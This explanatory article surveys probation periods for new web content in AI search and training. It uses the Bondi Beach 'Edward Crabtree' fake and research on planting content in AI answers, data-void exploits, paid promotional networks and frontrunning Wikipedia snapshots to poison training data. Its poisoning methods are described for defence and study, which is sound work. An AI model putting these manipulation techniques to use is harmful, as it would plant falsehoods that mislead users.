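# Probation periods for new web content entering AI systems

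## What is a probation period for web content, and why would an AI system need one?

A probation period for web content is a time after publication when an AI system withholds, down-ranks or labels new content. AI companies take in text from the web both to answer questions as users ask them and to train their models, and both uses pick up pages that nobody has vetted. Anyone can publish a false page in minutes, but finding out that it is false tends to take longer, so a probation period is meant to give people time to check new pages first.

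### The Bondi Beach case

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. At about 6:45pm, a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed wrestled a gun away from one of them. The same day, somebody registered a web domain that imitated the address of The Daily Aus, an Australian news outlet, and published an article there about the attack. The article identified the bystander as Edward Crabtree, an invented 43-year-old IT professional. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) says the domain was registered just hours after the attack, though most fact-checkers give only the date.

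The forgery was sloppy enough that five minutes of checking would have exposed it, but the story spread anyway. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, points out that the article put the start of the attack at 2:47pm on Saturday, more than a day too early. The portrait of the supposed reporter also changed each time the page reloaded, a detail that EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* credits to the Belgian journalist Marie-Laure Mathot.

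Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), which carries reporting by the Australian news site Crikey, gives the fullest timeline. The article was on X by 9:46pm. At 12:20am Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, posted on X that the story was AI-generated disinformation. Five minutes later Grok, X's chatbot, first named Crabtree as the hero in a reply to a user. It gave several other users the same answer over the next hour or so. Its answers then began to vary. Some included both names, and later Grok called the Crabtree story fake news from a newly created website. At 4am it still occasionally gave the false name.

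Ruser was probably not the first to notice. According to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*, by about 11pm the television network 7News had identified al-Ahmed and experts had called the site a fake. Schenk (2025) had published a full debunking, *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, by 9:11 on Monday morning, Sydney time.

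So Grok gave its first false reply after the site had been exposed, five minutes later according to one account and almost an hour and a half later according to the other. This makes the case harder to use as a simple argument for waiting, because the correct information was already public when Grok repeated the false name.

How the article reached Grok is also unclear. Information Age reports that Grok at first answered correctly and changed its answer only after a user fed it the contents of the fake article. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* says that Grok cited the article itself. Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, sent journalists only an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". If a user pasted the text in, a delay on new pages in Grok's search would not have stopped it. A delay also would not have prevented some of Grok's other mistakes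 about the attack. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* lists several, including a reply that mistook genuine footage of al-Ahmed for an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.

The case gives an example of *detection time*, the time between the appearance of false or malicious content and its discovery by someone able to act on it. Counting from 9:46pm, it was about an hour and a quarter on Indicator's account and a little over two and a half hours on Crikey's. Both figures are rough, since the article may have been online before anyone posted it to X. They also make detection look faster than it was, because the people who discovered the article could warn readers but could not remove it from anything Grok drew on. The Daily Aus' *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation* mentions multiple messages from readers, which is how the imitated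 outlet learned of the copy.

### Two routes into an AI system

Web content enters an AI system through retrieval or training. In *retrieval*, software fetches web pages when someone asks a question, and a model uses them to answer. An *AI search* service uses retrieval to write one answer from several pages, usually with citations. In training, a model learns from a *training corpus*, a very large collection of text that its developers assembled beforehand. *Poisoning* means placing content where an AI system will take it in, to change what the system says or does. It can work through either retrieval or training.

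OpenAI runs separate crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) for search and training. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search features, and GPTBot gathers text that may be used in training. A site owner can allow one and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one visit to a fake news site could in principle provide text for ChatGPT's search answers that day and for training a later model.

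The effect of an error depends heavily on where it ends up. In retrieval, the software bases its answer on the pages it fetches. Once the publisher corrects a false page, or the search company drops it and refreshes its index, the next answer can no longer draw on the falsehood. The delay varies. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to register a change in a site owner's permissions, which is a different operation from dropping a false page but suggests the scale. Grok's relapses show that a system can give a corrected answer to one person and the old one to the next.

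Developers train AI systems on *snapshots*, copies of a site or of part of the web as it stood at one time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how planted text gets into training, using the snapshot CC-MAIN-2025-51 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the process it traces, a crawler copies the page, an extraction tool reduces it to plain text, and filters remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages and text that scores as low quality. Whatever remains goes into the corpus. If the publisher corrects the page a day after the snapshot, the snapshot still holds the old version, and so will every corpus that developers build from it unless somebody removes it.

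Removing a falsehood from the corpus does not help a model that has already trained on it. Graf and colleagues note that repair may require retraining from scratch. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested remedies short of full retraining. They trained research models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then continued training them on text that did not mention the affected countries. The falsehoods did not fade, and in one study the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

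Training on the true statements restored the right answers to direct questions. To test whether the correction extended beyond such questions, Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule uses those answers to select one of eight cards. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their answers in the game led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Models that went through the same correction but had never been trained on the falsehoods reached 88.4%.

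That is the most dramatic result, and it comes from an experiment in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to how the web usually looks, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. These were also research models deliberately given many false statements, not commercial products. Still, a developer who checked only the direct answers would have passed both sets of models.

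Mistakes in retrieval are therefore easier to undo than mistakes in training. But waiting does more harm in retrieval, because a person who asks who disarmed the gunman wants to know tonight, while training a model that is months from release usually doesn't require tonight's news.

### Why new topics are the weak spot

The Crabtree article had almost no competition, whereas a false page about a well-covered subject has to compete with thousands of others. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name *data void* to a search topic on which little or no reliable content exists. Its example is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people posting on Twitter and Reddit had got the town's name associated with "Antifa" on the first page of search results. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language*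 (2019), an account of Golebiewski and boyd's later report, explains that people abuse voids of this kind before proper reporting arrives and closes them.

An invented name makes a better data void than an obscure town because at first only its inventor has written about it. Startup Daily describes a user who told others on X that the hero was Edward Crabtree and then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was. Anyone who searches for that name is using a term the forger chose. Chatbots more generally have the same weakness. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots with web search cited a network of Kremlin-linked sites almost only when the question concerned narrow claims that reputable outlets had not covered.

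The Crabtree story lacked *corroboration*, support for a claim from sources that did not copy it from one another. Al-Ahmed's name had corroboration, because his cousin spoke to the Sydney Morning Herald, his family spoke to 7News, and the home affairs minister used the name at a press conference. When Schenk searched Google News for "Edward Crabtree" together with "Bondi", the results were fact checks, stories that mentioned al-Ahmed and one report about Grok's mistake. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* also found no credible report behind the Crabtree name.

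Counting mentions would have given a very different impression. Users reposted one of the false posts more than 2,000 times, according to Full Fact. Another post, examined by DW, described Crabtree as a fruit shop owner and father of two, details that Australian media had reported about al-Ahmed. An altered copy like this can easily be mistaken for a second source.

### A new page, a new source or a new claim

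"New content" can mean a new page, a new site or account behind the page, or a new claim. Content is often new in one of these senses but not another, so a rule about one sense does not cover the others. The following examples differ in which parts are new.

| Example | Page or post | Site or account | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Crabtree article | new | new | new | no |
| 7News naming al-Ahmed | new | established | new | yes |
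| Posts by well-known accounts that al-Ahmed was Christian or native to Australia | new | established | new | no |
| A false comment planted under an old article | old | established | new | no |

A rule that delays content from young domains would have caught the Crabtree article and correctly let 7News through. It would not have stopped the posts from well-known accounts, which Indicator says include the pollster Rasmussen Reports. Those posts and the 7News report match in every column but the last, so no measure of age can distinguish them. The planted comment uses the method that Graf and colleagues study. Many websites let strangers add text, so an attacker can benefit from a page's age and reputation without owning the page.

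People can also make new claims about old material. After the attack, people circulated a photograph of a man in a cricket shirt, claiming he was one of the gunmen. DW traced the photograph to a 2019 Facebook post. The man in it only shared a name with the gunman.

One response is to sort sources by more than age. A *trust tier* is a class of sources or accounts whose new content is all treated the same way, which can range from immediate use to a full block. For instance, an AI search service might use an established broadcaster's reports immediately but delay using content from a domain created that morning.

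### Four treatments

The simplest way to handle new content is to withhold it. *Quarantine* is the strictest form: the system stores the content but does not use it until release, as if the Crabtree article had sat in a database until Tuesday. In *prepublication review*, a person must check the content before ordinary readers see it, as when an editor approves a change to an encyclopedia entry. But withholding content leaves a gap. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad content from a data void does not fix the void, because new malicious content can surface there until someone supplies something better.

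Down-ranking keeps the content available but places it below other results. For search engine users this is close to removal, since fewer than 3% of queries on Microsoft's Bing led anyone to the second page when Golebiewski and boyd wrote. Down-ranking depends on having other results to place higher, and in the first hours there were almost none for the query "Edward Crabtree".

Labelling lets the content through with a warning. X users attached a note to one of Grok's replies about the Bondi footage and called it misleading, according to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. Labels can be slow, because X displays such a note only after users who have disagreed on other topics rate it helpful. In AI search, a warning can also be lost when the model rewrites its sources into a single answer. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines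 show warning banners on data-void queries and pass them on to chatbots. Some search engines already show such banners, but inconsistently.

Instead of waiting a fixed time, a system can require corroboration and use a claim once independent sources support it, however long that takes. Newsrooms have their own versions of this rule. It would have stopped Crabtree, but it would also hold back a true report for as long as only one outlet had it. The system also has to test whether the sources are independent, since extra websites are easy to make. For the Crikey piece, it took five minutes to get a commercial chatbot to pick a news event, invent a contradictory account of it and generate a whole news site around that account.

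### What waiting can and cannot do

Suppose a system waits *W* hours before using new content. If it takes someone *D* hours to discover that a page is false, and another *A* hours for that finding to reach the system, waiting keeps the falsehood out only if *D* + *A* is less than *W*. The same rule delays every accurate page by *W* hours.

In the Bondi case, *D* was between one and a quarter and two and a half hours, and *A* is unknown. A one-hour wait would have been too short even at the low end of that range. A full day would probably have kept the article out of search, but applying that wait to every site would also have held back 7News's correct identification until late Monday evening. People who asked Grok in the meantime would have got no name, or whatever name another user had pasted in.

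*D* was short because people around the world were paying attention to the attack. Indicator found that volunteer fact-checkers on X wrote 358 notes about al-Ahmed's identity in three days, and that he was the subject of more than 11% of all the notes they wrote on the day of the attack. A false page about an obscure product or a small town's water supply doesn't get that attention, and a probation period of any length can end without anyone having opened it.

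## How quickly does new web content reach AI answers, and how often does false content get through?

The effect of a probation period would depend on how soon AI systems use new pages without one. In experiments from 2026, posts on established publishing platforms often appeared in AI search answers within a day or two, and in one case within an hour. Pages on obscure sites tended to take much longer, and many never appeared.

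Most of these experiments used invented claims because the web holds so much text that nobody can tell where an AI service found an ordinary statement. But if a service describes a spacecraft protocol that doesn't exist, it almost certainly got the idea from the people who made it up.

### The sites that AI search cites most

The broadest of these experiments comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI search services. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six the Chinese-language web (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). In March 2026 the researchers asked each service the same 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

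A small number of domains received a large share of those citations. The 20 domains each service cited most accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of a service's ten most cited domains, though the cited pages on those domains were not necessarily user posts.

In April, Liu and colleagues tested how hard it was to publish on 22 platforms linked to the cited domains. They tried to open three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 18 platforms, posts went live within minutes or with no visible delay. Three others did not let the new accounts post at all, and review times on Reddit varied. The researchers rated 15 of the 22 platforms low or medium for both the difficulty of opening an account and the difficulty of posting.

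A few platforms make newcomers wait or earn some standing first, but most don't. NetEase took a week to register an account, Toutiao required at least 1,000 followers, and Reddit asked for karma, the points users earn when others like their contributions. A review that lasts minutes leaves almost no time to check whether a claim is true, so platforms that review posts this quickly do very little vetting for the AI search companies that rely on them.

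Some AI companies own platforms that their services cite. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that supplied 20% of Wenxin's citations. A company that owns both can see the age and history of every account on the platform, which an outside search company would have to guess, and could use this information to run a probation period.

### From publication to citation

For their main test, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine platforms that the services often cited. The topics were an invented technique for spacecraft fuel tanks called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained made-up names and statistics so that the researchers could tell when an answer drew on it. They then questioned all ten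 services every day for a week.

Eight of the ten assistants cited an article about the invented concept within those seven days; DeepSeek and Qwen did not. Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited one on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days.

The services also differed in how they answered after first citing the invented concept. The following table counts each service's answers about it from that day until the end of the week.

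| Service | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | none | never | never |

The last two columns can differ widely. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers but repeated none of the planted details. Liu and colleagues measured whether their text appeared, not whether the answer endorsed it, so an answer that linked to an article only to call it dubious would also count as a citation. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide to how often false content got through, though an imperfect one.

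The percentages in the table are also higher than those for the whole week, because they leave out the days before the first citation. Over all seven days and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

### Invented topics and familiar ones

Planted content about the invented concept appeared in answers much more often than planted content about the other two topics. After the first citation, 62.9% of answers about the concept cited a planted article, against 36.4% for the keyboard and 18.8% for the debate about programmers. Planted details appeared in 32.2% of answers about the concept, 4.7% of those about the keyboard and 3.5% of those about the debate. Only three services cited any planted article about the keyboard, and only three cited any about the debate.

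The gap is probably wider over the whole week. Liu and colleagues give the number of citations for each topic but only a combined total of answers. If the answers were divided evenly among the topics, roughly 39% of answers about the concept cited a planted article, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate.

The low figures for the debate are unsurprising, since that topic was never a data void. The keyboard was just as fictional as the protocol, but the questions about it were the kind shoppers ask, which a service can answer from pages about real keyboards. So a false claim may need a void around the question, which an invented name doesn't guarantee. The experiment cannot settle this, because the three topics differed in novelty and competition as well as in the kind of question.

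One invented concept is weak evidence for a general claim, so the researchers repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a soymilk shop, a theme park and a television show. They published one post about each on three often-cited platforms and collected 2,100 answers over a week. Nine of the ten inventions appeared in at least one service's answers, four on the first day and five on the second. Of all the answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail.

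No service mentioned the tenth invention, a scented storage box. According to the researchers, the services seem to have misread its name and looked for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten inventions.

### An hour after the last post

Companies already sell this kind of placement as *generative engine optimization* (GEO), the practice of trying to make a client more visible in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented medical-sounding imaging method. The payment cleared at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. At 19:44 the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the planted details. The AI services' answers had not included those details before the purchase.

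The answer appeared an hour after the last post. Although much of the world was watching the Bondi Beach case, detection there took slightly more than an hour even on the most generous account.

This single purchase produced a confirmed citation on only one service, so it gives an idea of how short the delay can be but is weak evidence of the usual delay. The vendor posted from accounts with a history of other commercial work, so a rule aimed only at new accounts would have let all 13 posts through.

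### Citations to pages that no longer exist

The researchers also tested how quickly false content disappears from AI answers. They deleted all 27 of their original articles after the eleventh day and kept asking the same questions for four more days.

Citations fell after the deletion but did not stop. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept through the fifteenth day, when the test ended, and several other services kept citing deleted pages at a low rate. Mainly Qwen cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, while Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterwards. Liu and colleagues think the services were using stored copies or indexes they had not yet refreshed.

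This gives a rough first estimate of *A*, the time between someone discovering a falsehood and the AI system acting on it. If the publisher only takes the page down, *A* can be at least four days. A search company warned directly could presumably block a page much faster. Still, the result supports holding a doubtful page back at the start rather than letting it in and relying on later deletion to undo the damage.

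### When nobody cites the page

The planted articles so far were all on platforms that AI search services already cited often. To test how much the platform mattered, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair matched in length and structure, but one went on an often-cited platform and the other on a platform the services rarely or never cited.

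In every pair, the article on the often-cited platform appeared first. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before any service cited one. The least successful was a WordPress blog the researchers hosted themselves. They published 40 posts there, and after a week no service had cited any.

Extra posts on a favoured platform mostly added repetition. In another test, the researchers published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented products on the Chinese portal Sohu. The product with one article received 24 citations across the ten services, and the product with 20 received 128. This suggests diminishing returns, but it is only a rough indication because the products also differed in other ways.

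The blog result looks like an informal probation period. A new page on a small site has to get into a search index and then outrank other pages before it reaches a model, so small sites can face a wait even if no AI company decided to impose one.

A well-known stunt from early 2026 seems to contradict this. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a contest that never happened, with Germain in first place. The article appeared on Germain's personal website, which gets little traffic. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told Pierre-Louis that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

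The topic partly explains why this small site succeeded in a day when 40 blog posts failed in a week. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data on searches for the topic were a flat line, so the site had nothing to compete with. The site itself probably matters too, because a working journalist's website is likely to have links from elsewhere and already be in search indexes, even if few people read it.

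After the stunt, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a competing article that claimed the title, but the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain as champion. Germain guesses that the BBC's report about the stunt had strengthened the original claim by repeating it, even though the report said it was false. If so, debunking a false claim can help keep it in AI answers. This is only one anecdote, and Germain's explanation is a guess, but it gives some reason to doubt that a topic becomes safe as soon as reliable outlets write about it.

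### One page in each of 56 data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested data voids more systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They constructed 56 voids in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one false but harmless page for each. Some voids concerned a recent event, as with the claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Others used a newly coined term, a term that had fallen out of use, an odd name for a familiar concept, or a loaded question about a conspiracy. Golebiewski and boyd had already described all five kinds for ordinary search engines.

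The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses. They counted an attempt as a success if the response used the page's content or listed a link to it, which happened in 31% of responses. Of all responses, 28.6% did both, 1.0% used the content without a link, and 1.4% only listed the link.

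The researchers also varied the pages' visibility. The 20 high-visibility pages went on a site that was more than six years old, had links from other sites and that Google indexed automatically. The 21 medium-visibility pages went on brand-new sites, and the researchers submitted them to Google by hand. The 15 low-visibility pages also went on brand-new sites, but the researchers left them for search engines to find.

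| Service | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Twenty-five days after the planted pages went online, none of the 135 responses about the low-visibility voids contained anything from them. This is consistent with the failed WordPress blog test and covers a period more than two weeks longer.

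The 31% describes what three services did with pages that were 25 days old, not how quickly they picked up new content. Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours. Crawlers associated with AI companies reached the high-visibility pages only after ten days, and the researchers could not track crawlers on the other sites. They then questioned the services daily and took their final measurements on day 25, once the results had settled. A two-week probation period would already have ended for every page, so it would not have changed the result unless somebody had spotted the falsehoods in the meantime.

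#### Breaking news

Pages about recent events did best, with odds of success 3.57 times the average for the five kinds of void (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 8.2). If the average odds gave a page a 30% chance of success, the central estimate would raise that to about 60%. Conspiracy questions did worst, at 0.29 times the average odds.

Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that the news pages benefited from a preference for recent material and from their connection to a real event, and that loaded questions made the models answer more cautiously.

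The breaking-news figure is weak evidence about events like mass shootings, because for ethical reasons the researchers used trade fairs, conferences and similar events, which attract far fewer reporters. The one exception was a page that tied a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails to the heavily covered Epstein case, and it succeeded in only one of nine responses. That result is consistent with the idea that heavy coverage fills the information gaps that let false content through, though one page can't establish this. The study also doesn't cover the first hours of a news event, when coverage is thinnest and a delay would matter most.

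#### Warnings

A false claim does less harm if the answer casts doubt on it. Guerra and colleagues looked for warnings in the 149 responses that used planted content and found them in 40, or 26.8%. They counted even a phrase such as "not yet confirmed" as a warning. The other 109 responses, about 22% of all responses in the study, passed the content on without any warning.

The services gave more warnings when questions were sceptical. ChatGPT added a warning in 7 of 13 cases when the user sounded doubtful, whereas Gemini did so in 1 of 18 cases when the question was neutral. Scepticism did not reliably keep the planted content out. Asking the services to prioritise newer discussions raised the content's success rate from 32.1% to 37.5% for Gemini and from 32.1% to 35.7% for Perplexity, but did not raise it for ChatGPT. These increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

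These rates apply to people who ask about the planted claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that the user had already learned the term from a forum post or an acquaintance, and the Fudan researchers likewise asked about things they had made up. The 31% figure is therefore not the share of ordinary AI answers that contain planted falsehoods.

### Was it the age of the site?

The evidence that AI search already treats new websites as less trustworthy is weaker than the two studies together suggest.

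The medium- and low-visibility pages were all on brand-new sites, and the deliberate difference between the two groups was that the researchers had submitted one to Google. The submitted pages got through in 29% of responses and the others in none. Indexing can explain this gap, but age can't, because the sites were equally young.

The high- and medium-visibility conditions differ in age, but also in links, previous content and automatic indexing, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge. Results also varied by service. Gemini strongly favoured the old site, while ChatGPT used pages on the new sites slightly more often than those on the old one. ChatGPT's result would be odd if its search heavily penalised young domains, although a short penalty could have expired before day 25.

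Links may account for some of the disagreement. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tracked citations for 90 days in 143,249 answers to questions about home internet in the United States. They compared pages only with other pages on the same website, so that a site's general popularity could not distort the result. A page one standard deviation higher in the number of websites linking to it received 33.7% more citations from Gemini and 3.7% more from ChatGPT. The Abu Dhabi data show the same contrast, as the well-linked site helped greatly with Gemini and not at all with ChatGPT. But Chen and Koudas measured the links after the citations, so some pages may have gained links because AI services cited them.

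Within a website, pages one standard deviation older received 5.1% fewer citations. The effect is small, and it failed one of the five tests the study required before calling a result real. Still, it gives no sign that new pages on an existing site face a penalty.

There seems to be an informal delay for sites that search engines haven't found or that nobody links to, whether those sites are new or just small. A new post on a popular platform skips the delay because the platform has been established for years. This is close to backwards as a defence against manipulation, since it delays an honest newcomer with a website but not a stranger who opened an account on a big platform the same day.

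Liu and colleagues propose that AI search services give less weight to recent user posts and watch for clusters of posts that appear at the same time. They did not test either idea, and they warn that such signals need careful handling of uncertainty. Nobody has published an experiment that puts the same kind of page on sites that match in links and indexing and differ only in age, then collects AI answers daily from the first hour. Claims about what a domain-age rule would prevent are therefore partly guesswork.

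### Paid content in ordinary answers

Experiments with invented topics show that planted content can get through, but not how much planted content already exists. In November, Tang, Wang and colleagues approached that question in *GEOHUNTER* (2026) by mapping one commercial network that publishes promotional articles for AI assistants to find.

The researchers first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, which revealed two accounts that certainly belonged to the business. They collected the names of other clients from those accounts' articles, searched for more accounts that promoted the same names, and kept the ones whose posts looked coordinated, for instance because several accounts promoted the same client on the same day. They repeated this on three Chinese platforms and found 1,985 accounts to analyze, with 466,357 articles that they classified as promotional.

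Almost all of that is inferred, since only the first two articles were known purchases. In a hand check, 92.3% of the accounts the method accepted belonged to the network. But the check included only seven unrelated accounts, and the method wrongly accepted five of them, so it provides little evidence of how well the method excludes unrelated accounts.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Wenxin, for recommendations in nine categories where the network had clients. Of the 1,580 different pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from an account in the network. The share rises to 7.2% if copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that mentions a client is included. The 20% figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share on all three measures, and it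 drew 27% of its citations from Baidu's own Baijiahao platform. DeepSeek, which had ignored the Fudan team's inventions, had the lowest share on the broadest measure, at 5%.

The questions targeted the network's markets, so these percentages would be lower for AI answers in general. On the other hand, the study covers only one network, and the researchers estimate they found about two-thirds of the accounts on its main platform that their search method could have reached.

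In a second round of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. It is unclear how much the promotion contributed to the clients' rate, which seems high for lesser-known brands. Some of them also get genuine coverage, and the number of articles about a client had no relation to how often the assistants named it. Naming was linked to citation in the first round, when assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others. Tang and colleagues describe these findings only as associations.

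Promotional content can also be true. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test that comes closer to measuring outright fraud, in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Only 9% of the answers with a risky site warned the shopper away from it, and 57% recommended shopping there. The results don't separate young sites from old ones, so we can't tell how many of these answers a probation period would have changed.

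A short probation period would probably have changed few AI answers affected by the promotional network. Among the 111 smaller brands with at least 50 articles each, Tang and colleagues found that a brand's longest campaign typically ran for 196 days. Holding back every new article for a week would delay the start of such a campaign, but articles would then get through each day as they reached a week old. Requiring corroboration would also be unreliable, because the network republishes its own articles. Articles from Bilibili, the video site where the researchers began, reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. A system that counted these copies as separate sources would mistake them for corroboration.

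The network's work for one bicycle brand shows both problems. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named the brand. Many described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked AI systems to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews also described the hierarchy, but named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

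## Would holding back new content protect training data?

Holding back new content would probably protect the part of a training corpus that comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers check edits and undo most of the bad ones within a day or two. It would do much less for the rest of the web, where usually nobody checks new text.

### How a short-lived edit becomes permanent

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that text planted on Wikipedia can get into an AI model's training data even if it is removed within minutes, as vandalism there often is.

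Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers download scheduled snapshots from its host, the Wikimedia Foundation. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots in 2022, the copying of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and followed a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when the copying would reach a particular article. In this attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, a bad edit only had to be live at that moment to stay in the snapshot for good.

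"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have got a bad edit into a Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate depends on how accurately an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and how quickly editors undo bad edits. The paper's predictions of the copying time were mostly right to within about half an hour. A search of the comments on 18 months of edits, looking for words that mark a reversion (an edit that undoes an earlier one), found that about 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

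The researchers did not test this on the real site because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. The 6.5% estimate is cautious in that it assumes only one attempt per article and unfavourable timing throughout. But Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to edit hundreds of thousands of articles in a day, so the figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could really corrupt.

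The researchers also analysed Wikipedias in 35 other languages, and 22 were easier targets than the English one. The estimates for the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in those languages, because it makes up more of the good text available.

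### Two ways to outlast a bad edit

A frontrunning edit only has to survive until it is copied. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, and both try to make the delay before copying longer than the time it takes to detect the edit.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, such as 24 hours. An attacker then can't know when an article will be copied, and has to keep the bad edit online for the whole period to be sure of success. The researchers put the average detection time at 2.5 hours. An edit that stays online that long has a 2.5/24, or about 10.5%, chance of being copied. Randomising would therefore protect about 89.5% of articles.

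The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% that was exposed without any defence, because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate. A rougher but fairer baseline is the 32% of reverted edits that lasted more than an hour, since an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. Against that baseline, randomising would cut the chance of success by about two-thirds.

The other defence is a true hold, and it has four steps:

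1. Wikimedia copies the article as usual.
2. It keeps the copy for a fixed time, such as a day, without releasing it.
3. It applies to the copy any corrections that trusted editors made to the live article in the meantime.
4. It releases the corrected copy.

Wikimedia would need to apply editors' corrections to the copy during the waiting time, because releasing the same copy a day late would leave the bad edit in it. The editors must also be trusted, or an attacker could use the waiting time to delete true statements from the copy.

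In the English data, editors undid 50% of eventually reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Extending the probation period from five minutes to a day would therefore reduce the share of these edits still in place when it ends from a half to a tenth. A day's delay would make very little difference to training.

Carlini and colleagues admit that both defences have gaps. Detection time varies a lot between articles, so an attacker can pick a quiet article or a language with few moderators. Someone with several accounts can restore an edit after an editor removes it. Some harmful changes may also look fine to a human reader, in which case a longer wait would not help.

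### How fast do editors catch bad edits?

The 90% figure is probably too high. The researchers assumed that every reversion undid the edit just before it, which makes detection look faster than it was when the vandalism came from an earlier edit. They also counted only edits that somebody eventually undid, so a falsehood that has gone unnoticed for five years is missing from the data instead of counting as a slow detection.

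More recently, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted 467 million reverted edits in the full history of all Wikimedia's wikis, which include dictionaries and other projects besides Wikipedia (*spike_T426469_revert_window.md*).

| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits already undone |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55.1% |
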